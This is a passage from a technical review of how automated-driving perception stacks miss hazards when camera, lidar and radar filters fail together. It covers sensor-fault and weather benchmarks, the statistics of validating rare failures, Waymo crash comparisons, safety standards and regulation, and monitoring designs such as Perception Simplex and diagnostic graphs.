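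Lidar faults caused far more safety violations than camera faults. Across the 100 scenarios, a tilted lidar caused an average of 95 violations, while a tilted camera caused 0.6. A broken camera lens, the most harmful camera fault, caused 34. Apollo's sensor fusion could use lidar data to correct a misaligned camera, but it could not use camera data to correct a misaligned lidar. The violations included blocking traffic and failing to reach the destination, so not all of them were missed hazards.

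A second sensor does not help when only the first can measure the relevant property. A yellow tint in the camera image made Apollo read yellow traffic lights as green, and lidar could not correct the error because it does not measure colour.

Tian and colleagues then repeated some of the failures with a real Apollo vehicle, using cardboard boxes as other road users. They reproduced 82% of the selected failures caused by a tilted lidar, 60% of those caused by a partly covered camera lens and 92% of those caused by strong light shining on both sensors. Strong light both overexposes the camera and reduces the lidar's range, so neither sensor can make up for the other.

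Testers can also compare sensors with each other, which requires no labels. This comparison cannot reveal an object that both sensors miss, and a monitor that checks camera against lidar has the same limitation. In the nuScenes counts from Cao and colleagues, both detectors missed half of the objects that at least one of them missed. This share was 18% within 10 metres and 72% beyond 50 metres.

Inserting an object avoids this problem, because the tester knows it is there even if neither sensor's detector finds it. However, the tester must think of the kind of object to insert, and MultiTest inserts only cars. Zhong and colleagues also cite research in which attackers used specially altered objects to defeat camera and lidar at once.

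### Lost and misaligned sensors

A fusion system can also fail when only one of its sensors stops working. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, tested seven camera–lidar systems for detection, tracking and depth measurement. They scored each system by the share of its normal performance it kept. All seven scored zero without lidar. Three also scored zero without the camera, including CLOCs and another late-fusion system, even though their lidar detectors still worked.

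The researchers confirmed that fusion was responsible by changing CLOCs so that confident lidar detections could reach the output directly, without a camera match. This raised its score without the camera from zero to 0.94. The change did not help when lidar failed, and it may let through false detections that the camera had been filtering out.

Misaligning the lidar by half a degree around the most sensitive axis also cut the scores of the three object detectors to between 0.41 and 0.45. At 60 metres, half a degree shifts a point by about half a metre, roughly the width of a person. The test required a detected box to overlap the labelled one by more than 70%, so some of these failures were cars detected in slightly the wrong place. In the two tracking systems, delaying lidar data by 0.3 seconds reduced the score to about 0.4, while the same delay in camera data lowered it by only 10% to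 20%.

Newer detectors cope better when one sensor is impaired. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on altered nuScenes data. Losing camera views or many lidar readings had little effect separately, but losing both together greatly reduced accuracy, so testing each failure separately would have missed most of this drop.

Accuracy on clean data was also a poor guide to robustness. IS-Fusion scored highest on clean data but kept only 62% of that score on average when the data was altered. CMT started slightly lower and kept 67%. Beemelmanns and colleagues also found CMT the most robust of the five detectors they tested, which they attribute partly to training with one sensor's data randomly missing.

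### Snow, rain and fog

In bad weather, sensors usually keep sending data, but the data become less reliable. A health check that looks only for missing images or scans would not detect this. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on KITTI recordings with simulated weather. The table gives average precision for cars, in per cent.

| Detector | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog |
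|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | 82.7 | 34.6 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Focals Conv-F | 85.9 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 45.1 |
| Focals Conv-F with repair | 86.0 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| RoboFusion-L | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 85.5 |

EPNet made the fewest errors in the inserted-car test but lost more than half its precision in snow and rain. The "repair" adds small networks that correct each sensor's features before fusion and leaves the original detector unchanged. RoboFusion, which removes noise from image features and adjusts how it combines the sensors, lost almost no precision. Thai and colleagues took the EPNet and RoboFusion figures from earlier publications instead of rerunning those detectors, so only the two Focals Conv-F rows can be compared exactly.

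Performance can also fall suddenly as the weather gets worse. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy in simulated fog hardly changed between visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but dropped sharply at 50 metres, so a developer who tested only down to 150 metres would have missed the drop.

### Radar in bad weather

None of these weather tests included radar. Many fusion detectors leave it out because radar data contain clutter and can make the fused result less reliable if added indiscriminately, according to *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024). Yet radar should be most useful when cameras and lidar struggle. Fog and smoke particles absorb and scatter a lidar's laser light but barely affect radar's millimetre waves, because the particles are much smaller than the wavelength, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025).

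In *FogDrive*, Panwar and Varshney (2026) found that adding radar improved camera–lidar detection at all three fog densities they simulated. However, they applied the fog only to the camera and lidar data. They therefore assumed that fog does not affect radar, and their results cannot confirm this.

In *RAF* (2026), adding a camera to detectors that already combined lidar and radar improved results in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped only slightly and sometimes reduced accuracy. The paper also found that severe weather can leave only a few lidar and radar points on an object, so some bad weather affects radar too.

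In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), researchers tested sensors with a machine they built to spray water like a passing vehicle. The spray degraded camera and lidar performance but did not affect radar. One lidar lost 96% of its points because a film of water covered its optics. The spray itself also produced lidar points, which detectors could mistake for objects.

Smoke has had less testing, although it led to Zoox's July 2026 recall. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), a small wheeled robot drove through dense artificial smoke. Its lidar-based positioning failed immediately, with an average error of 12.8 metres, compared with 0.55 metres for a method that adjusts how it combines radar and lidar. *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026) also found that radar still worked in heavy smoke while lidar became much worse.

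Both smoke tests measured how well a robot could track its own position, not whether it could detect people. Even if radar detects a person through smoke, later filters could still discard the detection. Autoware's optional radar channel, for example, would discard detections of anyone moving at walking pace.

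## How much testing would show that the remaining gaps are rare?

A search can show that a gap exists, but not how often vehicles will encounter it on the road. The most direct way to find out is to drive the vehicles and count how often they encounter it.

### What failure-free miles prove

A *joint miss* occurs when every filter that should catch a hazard misses it. If joint misses happen at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a joint miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n* per mile.

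To show that joint misses happen no more than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one. One joint miss would raise the requirement to 474 million miles, and two would raise it to 630 million.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the company's total at 170.7 million at the end of 2025. The fleet added roughly 100 million miles in six months, and at that pace driving 300 million miles would take about a year and a half.

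A stack that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true rate is exactly one joint miss per 100 million miles, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without one. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about one per 2.8 billion miles.

The fleet also needs a way to detect joint misses. If no filter reports a pedestrian and the vehicle happens to pass a metre away, the log will contain nothing unusual. Crashes are easier to count. But if only one joint miss in 20 leads to a crash, 300 million crash-free miles show only that joint misses happen less than once in 5 million miles.

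The bound is weaker for rare driving conditions. If 1% of the miles are on wet nights, the fleet has driven only 3 million such miles, and the bound for wet nights alone is one joint miss per million miles.

### After a software update

Developers change their software many times in a year and a half, and Terrosi and colleagues found that a newer version can make a monitored vehicle crash more often. Unless there is an argument that test results from one version apply to the next, the count starts again at zero with each release.

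Suppose a fleet drives 250 million failure-free miles with the old version and 50 million with the new one. The new miles alone support an upper bound of one joint miss in about 17 million miles. If the developer could prove that the update at most doubled the rate, each old mile would count as half a new one, giving a total of 175 million miles and a bound of one joint miss in about 58 million. But this is hard to prove because the tests that compare two versions cover only the hazards their designers thought of.

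### Multiplying separate measurements

Testing two filters separately takes less driving than testing them together, but multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss a hazard if they tend to miss the same ones, as camera and lidar detectors do. A failure-free test on 30,000 hazards can support the claim that a filter misses at most one hazard in 10,000. Multiplying that rate for two filters gives at most one joint miss in 100 million hazards, a figure that would take 300 million hazards to test directly.

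The correct formula allows for this:

*P*(both miss) = *P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A missed)

A developer can measure the last factor by testing channel B on hazards that channel A missed, but this alone saves no driving. Among *n* hazards, A misses about *n*/10,000. If B catches all of those, the upper bound on its conditional miss rate is 30,000/*n*, and the bound on the product is again 3/*n*. The developer gains only by finding A's misses with less effort than driving until they occur.

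*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) develops a more careful way to multiply as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Earlier safety cases made claims about crash rates and detector accuracy without showing how one led to the other. The paper's template bounds the probability of a crash caused by one perception component's mistakes. It divides these crashes into *hazardous misperception patterns*, each pairing a driving scenario with a sequence of mistakes that would cause a crash in it.

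In one such scenario, a car is waiting to turn left and its detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames. The developer bounds how often the scenario occurs, how often the detector makes that sequence of mistakes and how often a crash follows, and combines the bounds. The developer uses separate bounds for different perception conditions so that poor results in one aren't averaged with better results in others.

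Salay and colleagues assume that all other components operate as designed, but in a gap, the other filters may work as designed and still miss the hazard. To cover gaps, a developer would probably have to apply the template to the detector, tracker and monitor as a single unit.

### Replay, silent running and disagreements

In *replay*, engineers run new software on recorded sensor data. Many computers can process different drives at once, so engineers can test a new version on years of driving in much less time. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash was a replay. Because recorded traffic cannot react to the new software, replay tests perception better than it tests driving decisions.

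The choice of recordings can hide gaps. A fleet that cannot store everything may save only moments that its software flags, such as hard braking or an uncertain detection. If every filter misses a hazard, nothing triggers the software to save the recording. Also storing some randomly chosen drives avoids this problem, but those drives contain few rare hazards.

In *silent running*, often called shadow mode, the new filter runs in the vehicle alongside the old one but has no control. The vehicle logs what the new filter would have done, which provides evidence from real traffic without exposing anyone to the new filter's mistakes. Tesla's 2016 plan for radar braking included a similar step.

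Engineers can also *mine for disagreements* by picking out moments when one filter reports an object and another doesn't, so that people need to label only those moments. If the filters' errors are independent, engineers can also estimate how many objects both filters miss, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If filter A alone finds *a* objects, filter B alone finds *b* and both find *c*, then under that assumption both miss about *ab*/*c*.

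The formula's estimate can be far off, as the nuScenes counts from Cao and colleagues show when checked against human labels. The camera detector alone found 8.6% of the labelled objects, the lidar detector alone found 22.4%, and both found 37.8%. The formula predicts that both missed 5.1%, but they missed 31.2%. Within 10 metres, the prediction is 2.0% and the true figure is 5.2%.

Engineers can find some of these joint misses afterwards in the vehicle's recordings. If the software first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, they can trace the person back and check which filters missed them at 60 metres. This only works for hazards that some filter eventually detects or that the vehicle hits.

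### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* tests rare cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the excess. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian in dark clothes on a wet night, and a simulator runs 100,000 encounters, half of them of this kind.

Each encounter's weight is its kind's true share divided by its share of the test. For hard encounters the weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and for ordinary ones it is 0.9999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. Suppose the stack misses the pedestrian in 50 hard encounters and in no ordinary ones. The estimated miss rate is then

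(50 × 0.0002 + 0 × 2) ÷ 100,000 = 0.0000001

or one in 10 million. Without importance sampling, the simulator would need about 500 million encounters to produce 50 misses.

The 50 misses give a 95% interval from one in 13.5 million to one in 7.6 million, but this interval leaves out uncertainty about the ordinary encounters. Finding no misses in 50,000 of them shows only that their miss rate is below about one in 17,000, a bound 600 times the estimate. The narrow interval therefore depends on the assumption that nearly all misses happen on wet nights. The estimate would leave out a gap in conditions that nobody thought to oversample.

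The weights for each kind of encounter need evidence too. If the hard kind makes up one encounter in 2,000, the miss rate is five times as high as estimated. The filters must also miss as often in the simulator as they would on a road.

### Crash rates of robotaxi fleets

Crash statistics include the results of gaps that nobody has imagined, so using them doesn't require a list of hazards. But crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, which US companies don't have to report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all companies that file federal crash reports, but compares only their mix of crash types. Studies of crash rates mostly concern Waymo, which publishes its mileage.

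The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that met or might have met this standard.

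The table compares these results with Waymo's own. A ratio of 1 would mean the same crash rate as human drivers.

| Source | Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| | Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| | Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 182 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
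| | Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |
| | Pedestrian injury | 7 | 0.08 (0.03–0.16) |
| | Cyclist injury | 9 | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) |

The intervals in the Waymo rows are calculated from Waymo's published figures. They are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the human benchmark as exact. Insurance claims are consistent with the results in those rows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower.

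These reductions are large, but injuries fell partly because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

The averages also limit how common some joint misses could be. Even if joint misses caused all seven pedestrian injury crashes, the upper end of the interval for their rate would be about one per 19 million miles. That limit applies only to misses that injured someone, and only to the software and places in the data.

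Below the ceiling, average crash rates can't show how often joint misses cause crashes. Suppose joint misses caused one injury crash every 20 million miles. They would account for 0.05 of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Removing them all would lower the rate to 0.62, which is well inside the current 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.78, and Waymo would look far safer than human drivers either way.

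Deaths are even rarer, and Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same fatal crash rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Neither comparison with human drivers includes freeways, so Waymo's 2026 incursions into closed freeway lanes would not have affected these ratios even if they had caused injuries.

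### What the standards require

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must make the known hazards acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge this, the developer sets an acceptance criterion and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of failure-free hours. The standard prescribes no universal figure. It does define a concept close to a gap between filters, *multiple-point functional insufficiency*, which is a weakness that causes danger only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere.

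ISO 26262, the companion standard for malfunctions, requires an analysis of *dependent failures*, including single causes that disable several components. But filters may all miss the same hazard without malfunctioning, so a developer who looks only for shared faults could overlook their shared weaknesses.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to analyse how a model's errors could cause harm, show that their data suit the intended use, and support their conclusions with an assurance argument. The data requirement is relevant to dependent failures because Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks trained on the same pictures shared many errors.

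UL 4600, a US standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case. The developer must justify claims that redundant parts fail independently and define *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show when an assumption in the safety case no longer holds. For a stack, one indicator could be how often the monitor catches an object that the primary system missed. If that rate falls suddenly, the primary system may have improved, or the monitor may now be missing the same objects.

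### UN and US rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single numerical pass mark. The rules also require monitoring in service and take effect in January 2027, according to the summary of The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

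The United States still had no national performance standard for automated driving in early December 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) announced in July that work on performance requirements had begun. The work includes a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to the engineering body SAE, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

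The regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website listed a first request for comments for October, but NHTSA does not appear to have published it yet. Later that month, the agency did propose equipment rules, including cyan lights for driverless vehicles (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). Published tests can set a minimum standard for handling known hazards, but developers will tune their software to pass them, so the tests are a weak way to find unknown gaps.

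A House committee voted 62 to 2 in May for a bill that would require makers of driverless commercial vehicles to show, through a safety case, that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). A broader bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, had no bipartisan committee agreement by mid-June. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft Act did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely (Smart Cities Dive). Without that requirement, regulators might never see a company's argument that two filters fail independently.

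### Fleet statistics or rare events

The case for robotaxis based on crash rates is strong as an argument about total harm but weaker as a forecast, because past crash rates come from past software on familiar roads. Some people would still rely mainly on crash rates. A reader commenting on Koopman's newsletter asked whether vehicles that are much safer overall, but less safe in some rare cases, would be worth accepting if far fewer people died.

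Koopman objects that rare events may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that there are so many different kinds that fixing the ones already seen barely reduces the risk. Suppose a fleet has one joint miss per 10 million miles. If five equally common situations cause all the misses, driving 200 million miles will probably reveal all five, and fixing them solves the problem. If 10,000 equally common situations cause them, driving the same distance reveals about 20, and fixing those lowers the rate by only 0.2%.

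Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, also write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective and says it judges readiness through its safety case. The disagreement is therefore more about how much a good average can make up for weak evidence on rare events than about whether to have a safety case.

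Developers could measure how heavy the tail is with the *Good–Turing estimate*. It divides the number of kinds of events seen exactly once by the miles driven, which gives roughly the rate of events of unseen kinds. In the example with 10,000 situations, about 20 kinds would have appeared once each in 200 million miles, so the estimated rate for unseen kinds would be one in 10 million miles, as high as the original rate. With five situations, most would have appeared several times, and the estimate would be close to zero. The estimate depends on how engineers decide whether two misses are of the same kind, and they need to know which filters missed each hazard. Waymo's public crash tables sort crashes by type and severity, not by which filters failed, so outsiders cannot make the estimate from them.

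## Which designs narrow the gaps, and what do they cost?

The cheapest remedies change what a filter can discard or what it passes on, without adding sensors. Their main drawback is more false alarms.

### Protecting clear obstacles from later filters

The Intel Labs monitor's "overlook prevention" stops either neural network from removing a lidar point that clearly stands above the road. Buerkle and colleagues chose this design because nobody can prove that a network will recognise every object. For obstacles that clearly stand above the road, the developer then only has to justify a geometric rule, which is much easier to analyse than a network.

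The rule also keeps points from harmless things. In the test on the Lyft recordings, false alarms came from low branches, plants growing over the road edge and spray behind a car. Others came from an inaccurate map, which put roadside objects inside the road. Buerkle and colleagues suggest adapting the filter to recognise spray. But that would let it remove points well above the road, which could include points from a pedestrian in the spray, so each exception of this kind reopens part of the gap.

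The protection also ends at the monitor's output. A planner that cancels any stop requiring hard braking, as Autoware's does, could still ignore an obstacle the monitor reported. Developers would have to apply the same restriction to every later step to keep clear obstacles from being ignored.

### Braking for occupied space

A system that reacts to occupied space doesn't need to know what fills it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, give a short argument for why this is enough to avoid a collision. A position *x* on the planned path is safe if it lies outside every obstacle *O*₁, *O*₂, …, *O*ₙ. That is the same as lying outside their union:

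*x* ∉ *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₙ

The software therefore has to detect which space is occupied, but it doesn't have to separate or identify the obstacles. Height matters only for deciding whether the car fits under an obstacle.

Fränzle and Hein use a similar idea in *Safer Than Perception* when a car has to steer around something in its lane. Their condition for the manoeuvre accepts any kind of obstacle, including a rubbish container, tyre, debris or parked car, so software that mistakes the container for a tyre still steers around it.

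Software that ignores an object's class can't as easily tell a plastic bag from a rock, or a signpost from a person who may start walking. It has to assume either that the obstacle will stay where it is, which is dangerous, or that the obstacle could move as fast as physics allows, which leads to more braking. Waymo's "damage score" was apparently an attempt to avoid braking for harmless objects, but it gave a utility pole a low score.

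Speed of response matters too. The Cruise robotaxi did brake for unclassified occupied space in October 2023, but too late to avoid the pedestrian.

### Keeping hold of an object

Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassified her, and Uber later changed it to keep them. The remedy is to attach the history to the object instead of its class, and to match new detections by position and movement.

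This makes the tracker more likely to mix up a cyclist and a pedestrian who pass close to each other, because it no longer uses their difference in class to tell them apart. It may then give the cyclist's history to the pedestrian and predict that the pedestrian will cross the road at 20 km/h. Uber's simulated rerun doesn't show how often such swaps happen, because it replayed only one encounter with one person.

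Setting a higher score threshold for starting a track than for continuing it helps when an object's scores hover around a single threshold. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.36, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.36 in four scans, and the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm a track. With a single threshold of 0.35, it doesn't confirm the pedestrian. If a new track needs 0.35 but an existing one, even a tentative one, needs only 0.25, all four scans count and the tracker confirms the pedestrian in the third.

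The same principle can apply to object classes. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, cite a test from earlier research for objects that the software labels as cyclists with a probability above 0.7. In each of the next five frames, the software must still label the same object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.6. The lower threshold allows for small dips in probability, but a drop to 0.6 or below triggers a warning.

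A tracker can also tolerate more missed detections before it drops an object. If a detector has an independent 30% chance of finding a pedestrian in each frame, it has a 34% chance of missing them in three given consecutive frames. For nine frames, as in the stopped-car example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the chance is 4%.

But a tracker that tolerates eight misses also keeps false objects longer. At ten scans a second, a track can remain for almost a second after its object has gone, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 12 metres in that time. *HALO* describes how a racing car may swerve around a false obstacle that exists for only a fraction of a second, or lose a real opponent, treat the overtake as finished and move across too early.

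Neither a low threshold for keeping a track nor a long memory helps with a pedestrian who never scores high enough to start one.

### Passing uncertainty forward

A filter that outputs only yes or no discards the difference between a score of 0.34 and one of 0.02. If it passes on the score instead, a later step can combine several weak signs of a pedestrian, or the planner can slow the car slightly until better evidence arrives.

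This works only if the planner interprets the scores correctly. A planner that used the inflated scores from the Intel monitor's lidar network without correcting them would slow down constantly. A partial response can also be too weak, as when a Waymo robotaxi slowed for floodwater but then drove into it.

Fränzle and Hein instead put the expected errors into the planner's decision rules. They study *guard conditions*, logical statements that must be true before a vehicle starts a risky manoeuvre. For example, a car may use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle only if the manoeuvre is necessary and the lane is free of pedestrians, cars and motorcycles. Even in this simplified example, the second condition combines 635 statements about what occupies which cell of a grid.

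Some perception errors are harmless. If the software detects only part of an oncoming car, it can still correctly classify the lane as occupied. Fränzle and Hein propose rewriting guard conditions so that they are equivalent to the originals when perception is error-free but tolerate errors better.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an oncoming car always covers six cells, the software correctly marks each with a probability of two-thirds, and it wrongly marks an empty cell 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, these are the results for one such group of cells:

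| Rule for blocking the manoeuvre | Misses an oncoming car | Blocks although the six cells are empty |
|---|---|---|
| At least one cell marked | 0.14% | 5.9% |
| At least two cells marked | 1.8% | 0.15% |

The stricter rule causes 40 times fewer false alarms but misses 13 times as many cars. Fränzle and Hein treat this choice as an optimisation problem in which the manoeuvre should be available as often as possible while dangerous decisions stay below an accepted limit.

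Both rules miss far fewer cars than any single cell, but mainly because the example assumes that cells fail independently. One network usually labels all six cells from the same sensor data, and a dark car in heavy rain could make it mislabel all six. If that happened in 5% of encounters, both rules would miss at least 5% of cars.

### Perception Simplex, a detector with proven limits

The remedies so far mostly rearrange evidence from existing detectors. *Perception Simplex* adds a simple second detector whose limits engineers can calculate. Bansal and colleagues built it around Baidu's Apollo software, which drives the car as usual. A separate safety layer then runs four steps:

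1. It finds obstacles in the lidar data with Depth Clustering, a geometric method without machine learning.
2. It checks whether Apollo's object list covers each of them.
3. For any obstacle that the list leaves out, it calculates whether the obstacle and the car could meet within the time the car needs to stop.
4. If they could, it brakes.

Depth Clustering goes up each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope between neighbours. It treats the lowest point as road. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it labels that point and all those above it as an obstacle.

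In the central proof, two successive beams hit an upright object on a flat road. The slope is 0 degrees on the road, *α* between the road and the first point on the object, and 90 degrees between the two points on the object. The slope therefore changes first by *α* and then by 90 − *α*. At least one of these changes is 45 degrees or more, so the method cannot classify the object as road. If only one beam hits the object, detection depends on whether *α* exceeds 10 degrees.

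Bansal, Kim and colleagues note in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) that nobody has been able to establish such limits for neural network perception.

From the height of an obstacle and the angles of the lidar beams, engineers can calculate the distance at which detection is certain. That gives a maximum speed:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Here *a* is the car's braking in m/s², *L* is the computing delay and *D* is the available stopping distance. For the simulated car, with an obstacle 0.75 metres high, braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues obtain a speed of 17.71 m/s, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The other rows below use their formula, and their rule of thumb for lidar range, for worse conditions.

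| Conditions | Distance for stopping | Highest speed with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, dry road | 21.1 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Clear air, wet road (braking of 4 m/s²) | 21.1 m | 12.9 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Haze, lidar range cut to a tenth | 9.9 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Dense fog, lidar range cut to a hundredth | 0.9 m | None |

In dense fog, where the lidar's range is 1 metre, the formula would still allow 13 km/h. But the method detects nothing at that range, because it needs at least one lidar point on the road in front of the obstacle, and the lowest beam of this roof lidar reaches the road 3.9 metres away.

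### What lies outside the guarantee

The speed limit is a substantial drawback. At 108 km/h, the same car would need 60 metres to stop, nearly three times the guaranteed distance. A lidar with more closely spaced beams would raise the limit.

The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it leaves out a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. It also leaves out objects below the chosen height, surfaces that absorb or transmit the laser light, and objects too thin for a beam to hit reliably. Detecting obstacles very close to the car requires extra lidars mounted lower.

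Within the safety layer, the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering then groups the points and filters out noise to reduce false alarms, and these later steps could discard an obstacle that the proven step had kept. The grouping step in the radar study by Brühl and colleagues similarly lost points that had passed the first filter. Bansal and colleagues list the steps missing from the proof as future work.

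The safety layer also corrects only one kind of error, an obstacle missing from the object list. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as one motivation for the design, but Uber's software had detected the woman and then predicted the wrong path. If its object list still contained her, the check would have found no fault. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar limit, in which the safety layer brakes for a deer while Apollo fails to detect it. Once Apollo detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal, because Apollo may be avoiding a worse collision.

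### How well Perception Simplex worked

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. Among 93,030 labelled obstacles far enough from the car, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. The automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the human label was too large or in the wrong place, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

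This is encouraging, although the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves. Even if all 7,565 obstacles were independent, finding no misses would only show that the miss rate was below about one in 2,500. They were not independent, because the same vehicles appear in many successive frames.

In simulation, the researchers deleted a vehicle from Apollo's output and varied the car's speed and distance. Below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer did as well as a car that had braked from the start. Above that speed, it had more collisions than such a car but still prevented some. The scenario contained a single obstacle directly ahead, so it tested the guarantee rather than performance in ordinary traffic.

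In a comparison without deleted objects, false alarms had little effect on the car's speed, though the car braked somewhat more often. Obstacle detection took little computing time, an average of 7 milliseconds compared with 69 for one of Apollo's own detection steps.

### Diagnostic graphs

A disagreement between two detectors shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Antonante and colleagues address this with *diagnostic graphs*, which link each possible fault to the tests that could reveal it. An algorithm then searches for the faults that best explain the test results.

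Suppose the camera, lidar and radar all cover the same stretch of road, and the lidar and radar object lists agree but the camera's differs from both. A single fault in the camera detector explains this. The alternative is that the lidar and radar are both wrong in the same way, which takes two faults. The simplest version of the method selects the explanation with the fewest faults.

That choice can be wrong in the cases that matter for gaps. If the camera alone detects a pedestrian whom lidar and radar both miss, the three tests give the same results as they would if the camera had reported a false object, which is the smallest explanation. A vehicle that ignored the camera would drive on. It would be safer to treat the disagreement itself as a reason to slow down, and to use the diagnosis later to find out what went wrong.

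Antonante and colleagues also prove how many simultaneous faults the method can identify without error. They applied it to Apollo's camera, lidar and radar detectors and its sensor fusion, with 16 possible faults and 18 tests. Each test compared two object lists for missing objects, wrong positions or wrong classes. The guarantee depends on how reliable the tests are:

| What a test does | Faults it can always identify |
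|---|---|
| Fails whenever any fault it checks for is present | Up to 5 |
| May pass if all the faults it checks for are present | Up to 3 |
| May pass if any fault it checks for is present | 0 |

If two detectors miss the same pedestrian, that rules out the first row. Tests of the last type are the easiest to build but carry no guarantee, although the method can still be right in such cases.

The researchers' simulator scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and turkeys on the road. The best version, which learns how reliable each test is, correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. A much cruder method, which always blames the least trusted sensor, reached 92.4%. These percentages overstate how well both methods work, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. The best version found only 67% of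 the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

Detecting that something is wrong is easier. Raising an alarm whenever any test fails was right in 89% of cases, so a developer who only wants the vehicle to slow down may not need the more elaborate inference. The method takes at most a few milliseconds, but it doesn't specify how the vehicle should respond.

Another scenario, in which a deer crosses the road, shows the monitor's value and its main weakness. Radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Camera and lidar both missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped for a few metres. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that treats a sudden disappearance as unlikely. This would work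 for the deer, which radar had already detected, but not for an animal that every sensor missed from the start.

### Monitors that respond only to relevant errors

A vehicle that brakes for every perception error will stop too often to be useful. Some errors, such as missing a parked car on a side street, do no harm, but missing a pedestrian ahead can be fatal. *Path-relevant* monitors therefore check whether an error makes the planned path dangerous.

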